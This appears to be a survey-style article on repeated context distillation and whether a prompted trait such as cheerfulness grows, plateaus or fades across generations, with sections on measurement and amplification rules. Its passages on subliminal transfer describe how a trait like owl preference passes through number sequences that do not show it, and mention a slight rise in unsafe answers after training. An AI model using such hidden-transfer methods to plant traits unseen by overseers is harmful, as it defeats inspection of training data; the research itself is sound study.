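# What repeated distillation does to a prompted trait: growth, plateau or decay over generations

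## How the loop works and how its versions differ

Prompt distillation, often called context distillation in the literature, trains a language model to behave as a written instruction asks even when the instruction is absent. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the instruction in its context, the text it processes before answering. Another copy, the student, trains on those answers without seeing the instruction. One pass is enough for most practical purposes, but a developer can repeat the procedure with the trained student as the next teacher. If the instruction asks for cheerfulness, the first student becomes somewhat cheerful without any instruction. The developer then gives it the same instruction and trains a second student on its answers. Over further generations, the cheerfulness might keep growing, level off or fade.

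Cheerfulness is the example here, but the trait can be any behavioural tendency that someone can score, such as sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), gloom or a liking for owls.

### One generation, step by step

A generation begins with a base model, here meaning the model before any training toward the trait, and a trait prompt, the instruction to show the trait. The prompt can be one line or a long description. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of eight to thirteen statements of character, such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control".

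The developer then needs questions whose answers can show the trait. A request to multiply two numbers gives a gloomy model little chance to show its gloom. Dhoot and colleagues used 960 open-ended situations that call for a decision under uncertainty, from personal finance to grant-making. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) used everyday dilemmas about work, health and life. In the classic form of the method, the teacher answers each question with the trait prompt in its context, and the developer stores the question and answer without the prompt.

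Leaving the instruction out of the training data matters because a student that sees it can reproduce the answers by following it, which it could already do, so training puts less pressure on its behaviour in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses this effect to suppress unwanted traits, and suggests that models trained this way may show the trait only when something in the context triggers it. Prompt distillation instead aims for a model that shows the trait without the instruction.

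Some developers next filter the stored answers, discarding those that break a required format or mention the trait outright. Others skip this step. The method in *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), for example, needs no check on the answers. The student then trains on the remaining answers. Finally, the developer tests the student without the trait prompt, preferably on questions unlike those in training. Dhoot and colleagues kept menus of two gambles with explicit numerical probabilities out of the training questions because their main test used that format.

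In an invented example, a user asks "I missed my train. What now?", and the base model answers "Check the app for the next departure." With the prompt "Be relentlessly cheerful" in its context, the same model acts as the teacher and answers "A free hour, how lovely! Check the app, then treat yourself to a coffee." The developer stores that answer with the question but not the prompt. After training on many such pairs, the student, with no prompt, answers "No worries! The app will show you the next one." This answer is more cheerful than the base model's and less cheerful than the teacher's.

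In a re-prompted loop, this student gets "Be relentlessly cheerful" in its own context before it writes training data. Its weights already lean toward cheerfulness and the prompt pushes the same way, so it might answer "Hooray, a surprise adventure!", which is more cheerful than anything the first teacher wrote. Or it might answer much as the first teacher did, because the prompt describes a level of cheerfulness that the first teacher had already reached. In a seeded loop, the trait goes in only at the start, and later teachers get no trait prompt. The second teacher would then pass on "No worries!", and its student could copy that tone, lose some of it or exaggerate it.

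### What training does to the student

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs by raising the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in them. These examples contain only the tokens the teacher sampled. If the teacher gives a 60% probability to starting an answer with "A", 30% to "Great" and 10% to "Check", each sampled answer starts with just one of the three, so the student needs many samples to learn the proportions.

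Matching the teacher's full token probabilities gives the student all three numbers at once, at every position in the answer. The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher distribution P and a student distribution Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)],

summed over the possible tokens y, and it reaches zero only when the two agree. With enough samples SFT heads for the same place, since its average loss differs from this quantity only by a term that does not depend on the student. With few samples it gets there less reliably. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, preferred the KL form because training on single sampled tokens throws information away and makes the updates noisy. To save memory they approximated each distribution with 100 sampled tokens.

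*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer variant in which the student writes the answers, without the prompt. The prompted teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token in the student's text, and training minimises D(Q‖P) instead of D(P‖Q). When the student cannot match the teacher perfectly, the older form pushes it to put some probability on everything the teacher might write, whereas the newer form lets it concentrate on the teacher's most likely tokens. Dhoot and colleagues also used this variant.

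Many of these experiments freeze the model's original weights and train a small adapter instead, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For each large weight matrix, LoRA learns two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. Roe and colleagues used rank 16, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

### Where the method came from

The practice began as a way to save space in the context window. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) used a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt improved their models but used up context and computation every time. Fine-tuning on the prompt's text would have had a different effect, which they illustrated with counting. A model with the numbers 1 to 63 in its context gives a very high probability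 to 64 as the next number, but a model fine-tuned on that sequence does not do so at the start of a new text, although it picks up the pattern quickly once the counting resumes. So they trained the model, without the prompt, to match the token probabilities that the original model gave with the prompt, using passages from a large corpus rather than answers written by the original model.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives the recipe in more detail. Half the text came from pretraining data and half from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. The developers ran a 52-billion-parameter model on the prompt followed by this text and stored its 50 highest log-probabilities for each token. They then trained models of all sizes to match the stored values.

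Snell and colleagues brought the method closer to the form the loop uses. Their teacher generates an answer from detailed instructions, and the student trains to give the same answer from an input with much less detail. Unlike in ordinary distillation, the teacher and student start with identical weights, so the whole training signal comes from the difference between their inputs.

Askell and colleagues suggested early on that context distillation could be applied repeatedly, and compared the result to a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity". Snell and colleagues describe a recursive variant in which the student becomes the next teacher, and credit it to Choi and colleagues (2022). They found it practical because the developer can keep updating one model without maintaining a separate teacher and student.

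### Four choices that separate the experiments

Experiments on repeated distillation can look alike and still test different things. Whether the trait prompt returns in every round is probably the difference that matters most. Write Pₖ(y | x) for the probability that the model of generation k gives answer y to question x, and Pₖ(y | u, x) for the same probability with the trait prompt u in its context. The base model is generation 0. In both kinds of loop the first student trains toward P₀(y | u, x), if the trait enters through a prompt. After that the targets part:

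- In a seeded loop the second student trains toward P₁(y | x). Perfect copying would hold the trait exactly where the first student had it, so any movement has to come from imperfect copying or from a training method that does more than copy.
- In a re-prompted loop the second student trains toward P₁(y | u, x). Perfect copying settles nothing here, because the outcome depends on how the old prompt acts on the new weights.

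The first round of training does not constrain how the distilled model behaves when it is given the prompt again. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Context Returns* about the student-written variant, whose standard objective covers only the student's answers without the prompt. The older variant has the same gap. A developer who re-prompts a distilled model is therefore relying on behaviour that nobody trained directly, and it could come out stronger, weaker or odd.

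Bhargava and colleagues re-prompted the model with the same prompt in each round. They treat a round as an operation B that takes weights θ and a prompt u and returns new weights, so θᵢ₊₁ = B(θᵢ, u). Roe and colleagues used a seeded loop, but seeded it by fine-tuning instead of prompting. They fine-tuned the initial model on a small set of example answers that another model had written to show the trait, then trained each later generation on its predecessor's outputs.

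Versions of the loop also differ in the student's starting weights. With a fresh start, each student begins from the base model, and only the data connect one generation to the next. Each student must move all the way from the base model's behaviour to the teacher's, and if training stops early it gets only part of the way. With carried-over weights, each student begins where the previous generation ended. In a seeded loop that trains by imitation, this student is identical to its teacher before training, so training on the teacher's samples does not, on average, move it in any direction. Chance variation in the samples can still shift it, and the next generation inherits the shift. In a re-prompted loop, a student with carried-over weights starts with what earlier rounds trained into it and trains toward a target that may be further from the base model's behaviour.

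So far the student has only imitated. Preference training works on a contrast between answers, and the common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Let g(y) be the change in the log-probability of answer y since the start of the round, log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), where π is the model in training and π_ref the frozen reference copy. The loss for one pair is

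−log σ( β [g(chosen) − g(rejected)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the method penalises distance from the reference. Imitation has a natural stopping point, the teacher's own behaviour. This loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers widens, so a student can in principle go past its teacher. In the DPO runs of Roe and colleagues the chosen answers came from the previous generation and the rejected ones from the initial model, which sets up a steady push away from the starting point. A developer can also use preference pairs in a single round: *Open Character Training* (2025) describes DPO toward eleven written personas, followed by supervised fine-tuning on text in which the model reflects on itself.

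In every case above, a reader could notice the trait by looking through the training data, but a trait can also pass through data that neither mention nor show it. This is called subliminal transfer. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it produce only number sequences. They discarded any output that broke a strict format and fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The resulting student named owls as its favourite animal more often than either the original model or a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher. The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing an origin. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, shifted a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5, which comes from a different developer. A loop that starts each generation from the same base model always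 meets this condition.

The table compares some of these designs. Cloud and colleagues' experiment has one round, but it would become a loop if the student wrote the next set of numbers.

| Experiment | Source of the trait | Student starts from | Training | Trait in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhargava and colleagues, repeated rounds | Trait prompt in every round | Previous generation | Imitation of token probabilities | Visible |
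| Roe and colleagues, main SFT runs | Seed examples, once | Base model | Imitation of sampled answers | Visible |
| Roe and colleagues, main DPO runs | Seed examples, once | Previous generation | Preference pairs | Visible |
| Cloud and colleagues, owl experiment | Trait prompt, one round | Base model | Imitation of sampled numbers | Hidden |

The two rows for Roe and colleagues differ in both training method and starting weights, so comparing them cannot show which factor causes a difference in results. Roe and colleagues also tried DPO with a fresh start in each generation and some SFT with carried-over weights, and these runs help separate the two factors.

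There are three views of what the loop does to a trait in the long run. The first is that the trait grows, because each round starts from a model that already leans toward it and pushes further. The second is that it holds steady, because a copy can at best reproduce what its teacher does. The third is that it fades, because every copy loses something that later teachers then cannot pass on. These views conflict only if they concern the same version of the loop. For example, cheerfulness could grow when every teacher gets the prompt again and fade when only the first teacher gets it.

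## How trait strength is measured and what counts as amplification

To decide whether a trait has grown, held steady or faded, a developer needs a score for each generation and a rule for comparing the scores. Both can be chosen in several ways, and the same chain of models can show growth under one combination of score and rule and decline under another.

### Scores from a judge model

A judge model is a language model that rates how strongly an answer shows the trait. Roe and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a scale from 1 to 100. They looked up the probabilities of the judge's 20 most likely first tokens and averaged the numbers among them, weighted by probability. For example, if the judge gives 75 a probability of 0.4, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 70 a probability of 0.2, the score is about 75.6. This average varies less than a single number sampled from the judge.

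The score also depends on the questions. Roe and colleagues wrote 12 for each trait, meant to let the trait appear without encouraging it. One for hopelessness was "I tried to cook dinner and it came out terrible." Pessimism about NVIDIA stock was measured more broadly than its name suggests. None of its questions mentioned NVIDIA, and the judge rated general caution, because Roe and colleagues thought the narrower trait was unlikely to survive many rounds.

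Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes do not average out. Suppose the judge only decides whether an answer shows the trait. Let q₁ be the probability that it recognises the trait when it is there, and q₀ the probability that it correctly finds it absent. If a fraction θ of the answers really show the trait, the judge on average reports the fraction

p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, which overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. If the true rate in a chain climbed from 10% to 90%, the measured rate would climb from 36% to 84%. The average measured rate could never exceed 90%, so a plateau at that level might come from the judge rather than the model. People can label a sample of the answers to estimate q₀ and q₁, and the developer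 can then solve the formula for θ. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels to narrow the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points.

This correction assumes that the judge errs equally often on all the models it compares. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that assumption on biology questions from an exam benchmark, using q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The same judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Fiedler also found that using one set of error rates for two models can produce a confident estimate with the wrong sign, making the worse model appear better. Those experiments compared unrelated models, but a chain could have the same problem if its eighth generation writes very differently from its first.

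### Keyword rates

When a particular word reveals a trait, counting that word takes less work, and anyone can repeat the count exactly. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, which studied a seeded loop with fresh starts. They fine-tuned a model to prefer owls, then passed the trait down ten generations of students that trained only on number sequences. At each generation they asked 20 questions that call for a choice of animal and counted the answers containing "owl", "owls" or "owlet". A human annotator checked 340 answers without seeing the count and agreed with it on all of them.

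The count still measures mentions, which are not quite the same as preferences. One answer counted as a hit because it named the owl as one of a pair of animals, but its focus was the relationship between them, and four of the seven language models that checked it classified it as showing no preference for owls. The count may also miss distorted remnants of the trait. Among 360 answers from generations five and ten, 12 expressed a preference for some other species, which none of the 960 answers from the comparison models did, but the keyword rate treats these 12 as showing no trait. Gloom and flattery are even harder to measure this way, since a gloomy answer can easily contain none of the words on a list of gloomy words.

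### Readings from activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They differ on average between text that shows a trait and text that does not, and this average difference gives a direction in the space of activations. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds such a direction for altruism. A judge rates pairs of answers from 0 to 100, and only pairs with one answer at 50 or above and the other below 50 remain. The direction v is the mean activation of the altruistic answers minus the mean of the others. The reading for a new activation h is then its projection, the length of h along v:

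h · v / ‖v‖.

A judge sorts the answers, so its errors can affect this measure as well. Vo and colleagues avoided that by comparing the models' activations instead of their answers. They took the average difference in activations between owl-loving teachers and the base model on the same prompts, then measured how far each student had moved from the base model in that direction. For each chain, they computed the direction using only teachers from the other two chains.

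A projection has no natural unit. *Neural Transparency* (2025) reports very different scales for different traits, even after dividing by the length of the direction. The scale also varies between layers of the same model. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the teachers' projections were about 12 at the eighth of the model's 28 layers and about 160 at the twenty-fourth, so the researchers reported each student's projection as a fraction of its teacher's.

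A positive activation reading does not prove that the trait is present. Vo and colleagues built a decoy direction from two sets of prompts about dolphins, with no owls involved, and the tenth-generation students scored 11.7 to 12.2 on it. They scored hardly any differently, 11.8 to 14.3, on a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins. The direction built from the teachers worked better, giving readings close to zero for a control chain that never had the trait. Even with a good direction, readings can differ from behaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, the keyword rate fell to zero while the activation reading stayed positive.

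### Compared with what?

In an invented example, a judge gives the base model 10 for cheerfulness without the trait prompt and 80 with the prompt in its context. Five successive students, tested without the prompt, score 50, 58, 63, 66 and 67. The fifth student's score compares with the possible baselines as follows.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Change at generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | +57 |
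| Prompted first teacher | 80 | −13 |
| First student | 50 | +17 |
| Previous generation | 66 | +1 |

If amplification means a rise of at least 15 points, the trait in this chain was amplified relative to the base model and the first student, but not relative to the prompted first teacher or the previous generation. Most of the gain over the base model came from the first round, which added 40 points. The first student is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of repetition, as is the seed model in a chain that starts from seed examples instead of a prompt. The prompted first teacher is a more useful baseline for a developer choosing between repeated distillation and keeping the prompt, and here it still shows the trait more strongly. Comparing each generation with the previous one shows whether the trait is still changing, but can miss a slow drift, because ten rounds that each add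 three points raise the trait by 30 without any single round reaching 15.

The −13 also mixes two conditions, because the teacher had the prompt and the student did not. In a re-prompted loop, every model has one score with the prompt and another without it. Giving the fifth student the prompt and comparing its score with the first teacher's 80 would show whether the later teachers had become more cheerful than the first. The prompted score matters because it measures the trait in the answers the next student will copy.

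Training can also shift a score when there is no trait to pass on. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained control students for one round on harmless answers from unaltered teachers. The students answered harmful requests unsafely slightly more often than their teachers did, at 2% versus 1% in one model family and 6% versus 4% in the other. These gaps are too small to prove much with 100 prompts, but a similar drift could add up over ten rounds, and only a control chain without the trait would reveal it. The paper also calculates a transfer ratio by dividing the student's change by the teacher's, but this ratio becomes unreliable when the teacher's score has barely changed.

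Some work on capabilities uses "amplification" differently. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), it means steady improvement that stays within what the base model could already reach with enough attempts, while "compounding" means self-reinforcing gains that go beyond this. By that definition, a loop that turned a one-in-a-thousand cheerful answer into the usual one would amplify cheerfulness without creating anything new. A rise in the trait score doesn't show whether the loop also went beyond what the base model could already reach.

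### Roe and colleagues' rule

Roe and colleagues give a formal definition for their seeded loops. Let s(M) be the trait score of model M on the evaluation questions, M_seed the model trained on the seed examples, and M_j the model after j further cycles, their word for generations. The change since seeding is

Δ_j = s(M_j) − s(M_seed),

and a run counts as amplification if

max Δ_j ≥ 15, taken over all cycles j ≥ 4.

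The 15-point threshold was chosen to exceed the noise between runs while still catching meaningful change. The baseline is well suited to measuring the effect of repetition, and starting at the fourth cycle excludes increases that disappear early. The cheerfulness chain would pass if its first student were treated as the seed model, because its fifth generation comes four cycles after that student and scores 17 points higher.

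The rule's weakness is that it uses the maximum score, so one high cycle is enough to pass. A chain that starts at 40 and then scores 41, 38, 42, 56, 39 and 40 passes because of its fourth cycle alone. The team has informally described the rise as sustained past cycle 4, but the formula does not require that. Longer chains are also more likely to pass by luck. If a trait does not change and independent measurement noise has a standard deviation of 8 points per cycle, a single cycle would reach +15 about 3% of the time. At least one of the three eligible cycles in a six-cycle chain would do so about 9% of the time, and at least one of the 17 in a twenty-cycle chain about 41%. A rule based on the average of the last three cycles would be much harder to pass by accident.

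A high starting score causes the opposite error. On a scale that ends at 100, a seed model that scores above 85 cannot rise by 15 points. Roe and colleagues chose the amount of seed data to bring the score past 5, 20, 40, 60 or 80, and at the highest setting the score could easily land well above 80. For hopelessness in one model, 14 seed examples brought the score past 5, 16 brought it past 40, and 18 brought it past 80. Some chains may therefore have started too high to count as amplification. Their DPO runs for two of the traits started near the initial model's score, with most of the scale still above them, so counts of amplification under DPO and SFT are not fully comparable.

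Twelve questions are also few enough that two can shift the average considerably. If the scores on two questions go from 5 to 95 and the other ten stay the same, the average rises by 15 points. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that 12 questions do not cover all the ways a trait can show itself. They say that with more computing power they would have used more questions, more samples and a stronger judge. In one apparent case of limited amplification, they read the answers themselves and could not tell whether the trait had grown.

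### Log-odds

A fixed threshold in points treats every part of the scale alike, although a move from 80 to 95 may take a much stronger push than a move from 40 to 55. Log-odds correct for this when the score is a rate. For a trait that appears in a fraction p of answers, the log-odds are

log [p / (1 − p)],

which equal zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. The table follows a chain in which every generation adds exactly 1 on this scale.

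| Log-odds | Share of answers with the trait | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | |
| −1 | 27% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 23 |
| 1 | 73% | 23 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 |

The push never weakened, but the percentages alone make the trait appear to level off after the fourth row. The 15-point threshold has the same problem, because a rise from 40% to 55% is a change of 0.6 in log-odds, while a rise from 80% to 95% is a change of about 1.6.

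There is some evidence that separate influences on a trait add up in log-odds. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked models whether they would say statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. They pushed the models toward the persona with examples in the context and with steering, which adds a trait direction to the activations. A formula that added the two effects in log-odds predicted new measurements with a correlation of 0.98. In percentages, the same effects followed S-shaped curves that flattened near the top. The additive pattern broke down under very strong steering. The experiment also involved no training, so it does not show that effects add up in the same way across generations of a distillation chain.

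Log-odds have practical drawbacks too. They magnify noise near the ends of the scale, where going from 57 to 59 trait-bearing answers out of 60 adds more than 1, and 60 out of 60 gives infinity. They also have to be calculated from a rate, and a judge's average on a 1–100 scale isn't one. An average of 50 could mean that every answer is mildly cheerful or that half are ecstatic and half are flat. A developer who wants log-odds should therefore first count how many answers pass a fixed cut-off.

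### Coherence and repeated chains

A high trait score can come from a broken model. One of Roe and colleagues' chains for superstitious optimism reached roughly the maximum score with answers that consisted mostly of lucky emojis. A broken model can also lower a keyword rate. When Vo and colleagues steered a model very strongly toward owls, the rate fell because the damaged text no longer contained the word. Both measures should therefore be read alongside a coherence score for the same answers. A judge can rate coherence, but a simple count of words per sentence is a useful check, since sentences in some of the DPO runs became very short while the judge still rated coherence fairly high. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model, can mislead because endless repetition is easy to predict. Roe and colleagues therefore also calculated it on short blocks of text, where earlier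 repeats cannot help the prediction.

Training adds another source of uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models trained on the same data with the same settings, differing only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. In the most variable case, their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 after one round of training. In a chain, each student also inherits random variation from its predecessors, so ten generations of one chain are not ten independent results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

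Extra answers from the same chain cannot make up for this. If chains with identical settings differ by a standard deviation σ_c, and answers from one model by σ_a, then the standard error of the average over C chains with n answers each is

√(σ_c²/C + σ_a²/(Cn)).

Suppose trait scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between chains (σ_c) and 20 points between answers within a chain (σ_a). Averaging 1,000 answers from one chain then gives a standard error of about 10 points, while averaging only 60 answers, 12 from each of five chains, gives about 5.

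A replication of a whole chain has to include retraining the seed model, because that step can greatly change the result. Roe and colleagues reran earlier SFT chains with new random seeds. When they kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 reruns showed amplification. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did, partly because many of the new seed models never acquired the trait.

### What a sound report contains

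For a sound report on the cheerfulness chain, researchers would fix the baseline and the threshold before the first run. In the report, they would first state whether the teacher got the prompt in every round and whether each student began from the base model. They would then give every generation's score with and without the prompt, alongside those of the base model, the prompted first teacher and a control chain trained without the trait. They would also include coherence scores and a few complete answers from early and late generations, so that readers could see what the scores represent.

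A study should run the whole chain several times from the beginning and include the runs in which nothing happened. Vo and colleagues report that they picked two of their three chains because the teachers' outputs passed the filter at a high rate, so their averages do not describe a typical chain. Error bars should reflect the number of chains and questions, not the total number of answers, because answers to the same question tend to be similar. Human raters should also label some answers from the first and last generations, so that readers can check whether the judge was equally reliable on both.

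## The case that prompting every new teacher strengthens the trait

The argument for growth starts from the claim that a prompt still changes a model's behaviour after a developer has trained that prompt into the model. The first student, without the prompt, acts roughly as the first teacher did with it. When the developer adds the prompt to this student, it becomes the second teacher and shows the trait more strongly than the first teacher did. The second student copies that stronger behaviour, and the developer prompts it in turn to make the third teacher.

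The trait can grow even if every student shows less of it than its prompted teacher. Suppose a student scores 50 for cheerfulness and the prompt raises that to 80. If the next student scores above 50, the trait has grown, even if the score is well below 80. The loss in copying may still bring on a plateau sooner.

The argument is weakest on what the prompt does to a model that already shows the trait. The prompt may strengthen the trait from whatever level the model has, or it may set a fixed level that the first teacher has already reached, in which case further rounds would not strengthen it. A developer can tell which is true after one round by prompting both the first student and the base model and comparing them. Bhargava and colleagues made this comparison, and the result led them to repeat the method.

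### One round of baking

Bhargava and colleagues call a round of distillation "baking". It searches for new weights θᵤ that minimise

D( P_θ(· | u) ‖ P_θᵤ(·) ),

the KL divergence between the model with prompt u and the student without it. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so the method estimates the divergence from samples. The prompted model writes N answers of up to T tokens each. At every position in each answer, the method compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, then adds up the mismatches along the answer and averages over the N answers:

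(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ D( P_θ(yₜ | earlier tokens, u, xₙ) ‖ P_θᵤ(yₜ | earlier tokens, xₙ) ).

Here xₙ is a question before the answer. Drawing these questions from a question-answering dataset helped the student's behaviour generalise sooner. The student trains through a LoRA adapter, often in as little as five minutes. The teacher's full token probabilities seem to matter. In a test with a prompt to write the user's input backwards, the researchers kept only the teacher's most probable tokens, and the behaviour did not generalise if they kept too few.

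Their first example is an instruction to be always sad. During training, an automatic measure of negative sentiment rose smoothly from the base model's level to the prompted model's. Stopping early therefore gives an intermediate strength, which they call "half-baked". A half-baked sad model wrote moderately sad answers throughout instead of alternating between neutral and despairing ones. This smooth rise is part of the intuition behind growth. If training can move a model part of the way toward a prompted behaviour, it might also move it past the prompted level, although the smooth rise doesn't guarantee this.

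The reporting is also inconsistent in places. For the match between the sad model's likelihoods and the prompted model's, the text gives r² values of −16.24 before baking and 0.96 after, while the caption of the chart it discusses gives 0.69 and 0.98. Both pairs show a close match after baking, but the values before baking are very different.

On instruction following, the baked models came within 8% of the prompted model's performance on questions kept out of training. When the prompts held worked examples for six reasoning and coding benchmarks, the gap was at most 1.4%. The gap was larger for news reports. Meta's Llama 3 correctly answered 65% of questions about Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, with a report of his arrest in its context, and 55% after baking. The researchers then baked a report of his release into the same weights, and accuracy rose to 77.5%, close to the 80% the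 model reached with both reports in its context. A second round of baking can therefore build on the first without erasing it, at least when the two prompts differ and do not conflict.

### Giving the prompt back

The argument depends on a baked model still responding to its own prompt, and Bhargava and colleagues found that it did on several tasks. Prompting the baked model again often brought sizeable gains on instruction following. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, a model with the worked examples both baked in and in its context scored about 81%, compared with Meta's published figure of 79.6% for Llama 3 with the same examples in context.

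Some of these gains may have little to do with prompting the model a second time. On ASDiv, another set of mathematics problems, the twice-prompted model gained 0.7%, while the worked examples had improved the unbaked model by only 0.2%. Repeating the prompt is unlikely to help three times as much as using it the first time, so chance or practice with the answer format may explain the difference. The benchmark figures are averages over three training runs, and only some benchmarks showed gains.

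Accuracy also has a maximum, unlike cheerfulness. A model told to reverse its input can do no better than reverse it completely. If the prompted base model succeeds 60% of the time and the baked, re-prompted model succeeds 80% of the time, baking in the prompt has made the model follow it more reliably. That supports the claim that a prompt keeps some of its effect after being trained in. It does not show that a model will become sadder than it was prompted to be, because a model can't exceed the instruction in these tasks.

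### Prompt Pursuit

In the repeated version, θᵢ₊₁ = B(θᵢ, u), Bhargava and colleagues shrink each round until it lasts a single training step. They call the result Prompt Pursuit, and its loss is

D( P_θ̄(· | u) ‖ P_θ(·) ),

where θ̄ is a copy of the current weights that the training step treats as fixed. At every step the teacher is the student itself with the prompt added, so the target moves ahead as the student approaches. The loss reaches zero only when the prompt no longer changes the model's behaviour on the sampled answers. For cheerfulness, that would be a model so cheerful that telling it to cheer up makes no difference.

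The paper reports accuracy gains of 15–40% over the original prompted model on instruction-following tasks. If the gains hold up, repeated prompting made the students more accurate than the first teacher, which copying that teacher perfectly could not have done.

However, the evidence behind the range is thin. The paper does not specify whether the gains are percentage points or relative improvements. For the range, it cites a figure that only illustrates the method, while the results for pursued models appear in other charts. Bhargava and colleagues call the results preliminary. Neither the main text nor the appendix gives scores by generation, so a reader cannot tell whether the gain kept growing or came almost entirely from the first repetition.

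The closest evidence on personality traits comes from a test of how well a model keeps its persona through a long conversation. An ordinary prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. The baked models' personas were stronger than the prompted model's and stayed nearly constant, and the pursued models' personas were stronger still and also nearly constant. The test measured stability across the turns of one conversation, so it gives little evidence about stability across generations. It does suggest that repetition strengthened personas as well as improving accuracy on narrow tasks.

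Bhargava and colleagues explain this by proposing that the prompt defines a meaningful direction in weight space, and that moving further along it extends the behaviour in a sensible way. They also checked for side effects and found that accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell by at most 3.4%. However, they ran this check on models baked once, whose weights had not moved as far as a pursued model's.

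### A model with constant odds

A little arithmetic shows why a prompt with a steady effect would lead to growth. Let pₖ be the probability that generation k shows the trait without the prompt, and let oₖ = pₖ / (1 − pₖ) be the odds. Assume that the prompt multiplies the odds by the same constant c in every generation, and that each student copies its prompted teacher exactly. Then

oₖ₊₁ = c · oₖ,

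so oₖ = cᵏ · o₀, and

log oₖ = log o₀ + k log c.

Each round raises the log-odds by the same amount, log c. If the base model shows the trait in 10% of its answers and the prompt raises this to 30%, the odds go from 1/9 to 3/7. So c is 27/7, or about 3.9, and each round adds about 1.35 to the log-odds.

| Generation | Log-odds without the prompt | Trait without the prompt | Trait with the prompt |
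|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | −0.85 | 30% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% | 86% |
| 3 | 1.85 | 86% | 96% |
| 4 | 3.20 | 96% | 99% |
| 5 | 4.55 | 99% | 99.7% |

The table uses hypothetical numbers to show how a weak prompt, which at first fails to produce the trait in seven answers out of ten, could lead to it appearing in almost every answer within five rounds.

This prediction depends on c staying the same. If the prompt instead always brings the model to 30%, the chain runs 10%, 30%, 30%, 30%. The first student is at 30% either way, but prompting that student again gives 62% if c is constant and 30% if the prompt sets a fixed level. The closest support for a constant c is Bigelow and colleagues' finding that separate influences on an untrained model add up in log-odds. However, baking changes the weights that process the prompt, so c could shrink or grow from round to round.

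The same reasoning applies to whole answers, and there it shows how intensity can grow as well as frequency. Suppose the prompt multiplies the probability of each answer y by a fixed weight w(y), after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With exact copying, generation k then has

Pₖ(y | x) ∝ P₀(y | x) · w(y)ᵏ.

In another invented example, a model can give a plain, cheerful or ecstatic answer, and the prompt weights these 1, 4 and 8.

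| Generation | Plain | Cheerful | Ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| 2 | 30% | 48% | 21% |
| 3 | 8% | 49% | 43% |
| 4 | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 22% | 78% |

The first teacher gives an ecstatic answer 6% of the time, but by the fifth generation most answers are ecstatic. Merely cheerful answers become more common for three rounds and then less common. The loop moves probability toward whatever the prompt favours most, so if that is a string of exclamation marks, the students will end up producing exclamation marks.

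### Later loops that refresh the teacher

No experiment published between 2024 and October 2026 appears to have given every new teacher the same prompt and tracked a character trait, such as gloom or sycophancy, in each generation. Roe and colleagues tracked seven traits, but in seeded loops. Several studies from 2026 repeat distillation with a refreshed teacher, mostly to improve reasoning, and their results provide evidence about whether the mechanism works.

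The closest experiment is in *CRISP* (2026), which trains models to reason briefly. Brevity is easy to measure by counting tokens, but it is very different from a personality. The teacher is instructed to solve problems concisely. The student trains on reasoning that it writes itself, without the instruction. Every M steps, the researchers copy the student's weights into the teacher, which keeps the instruction. Each copy in effect starts a new generation that keeps the weights trained so far.

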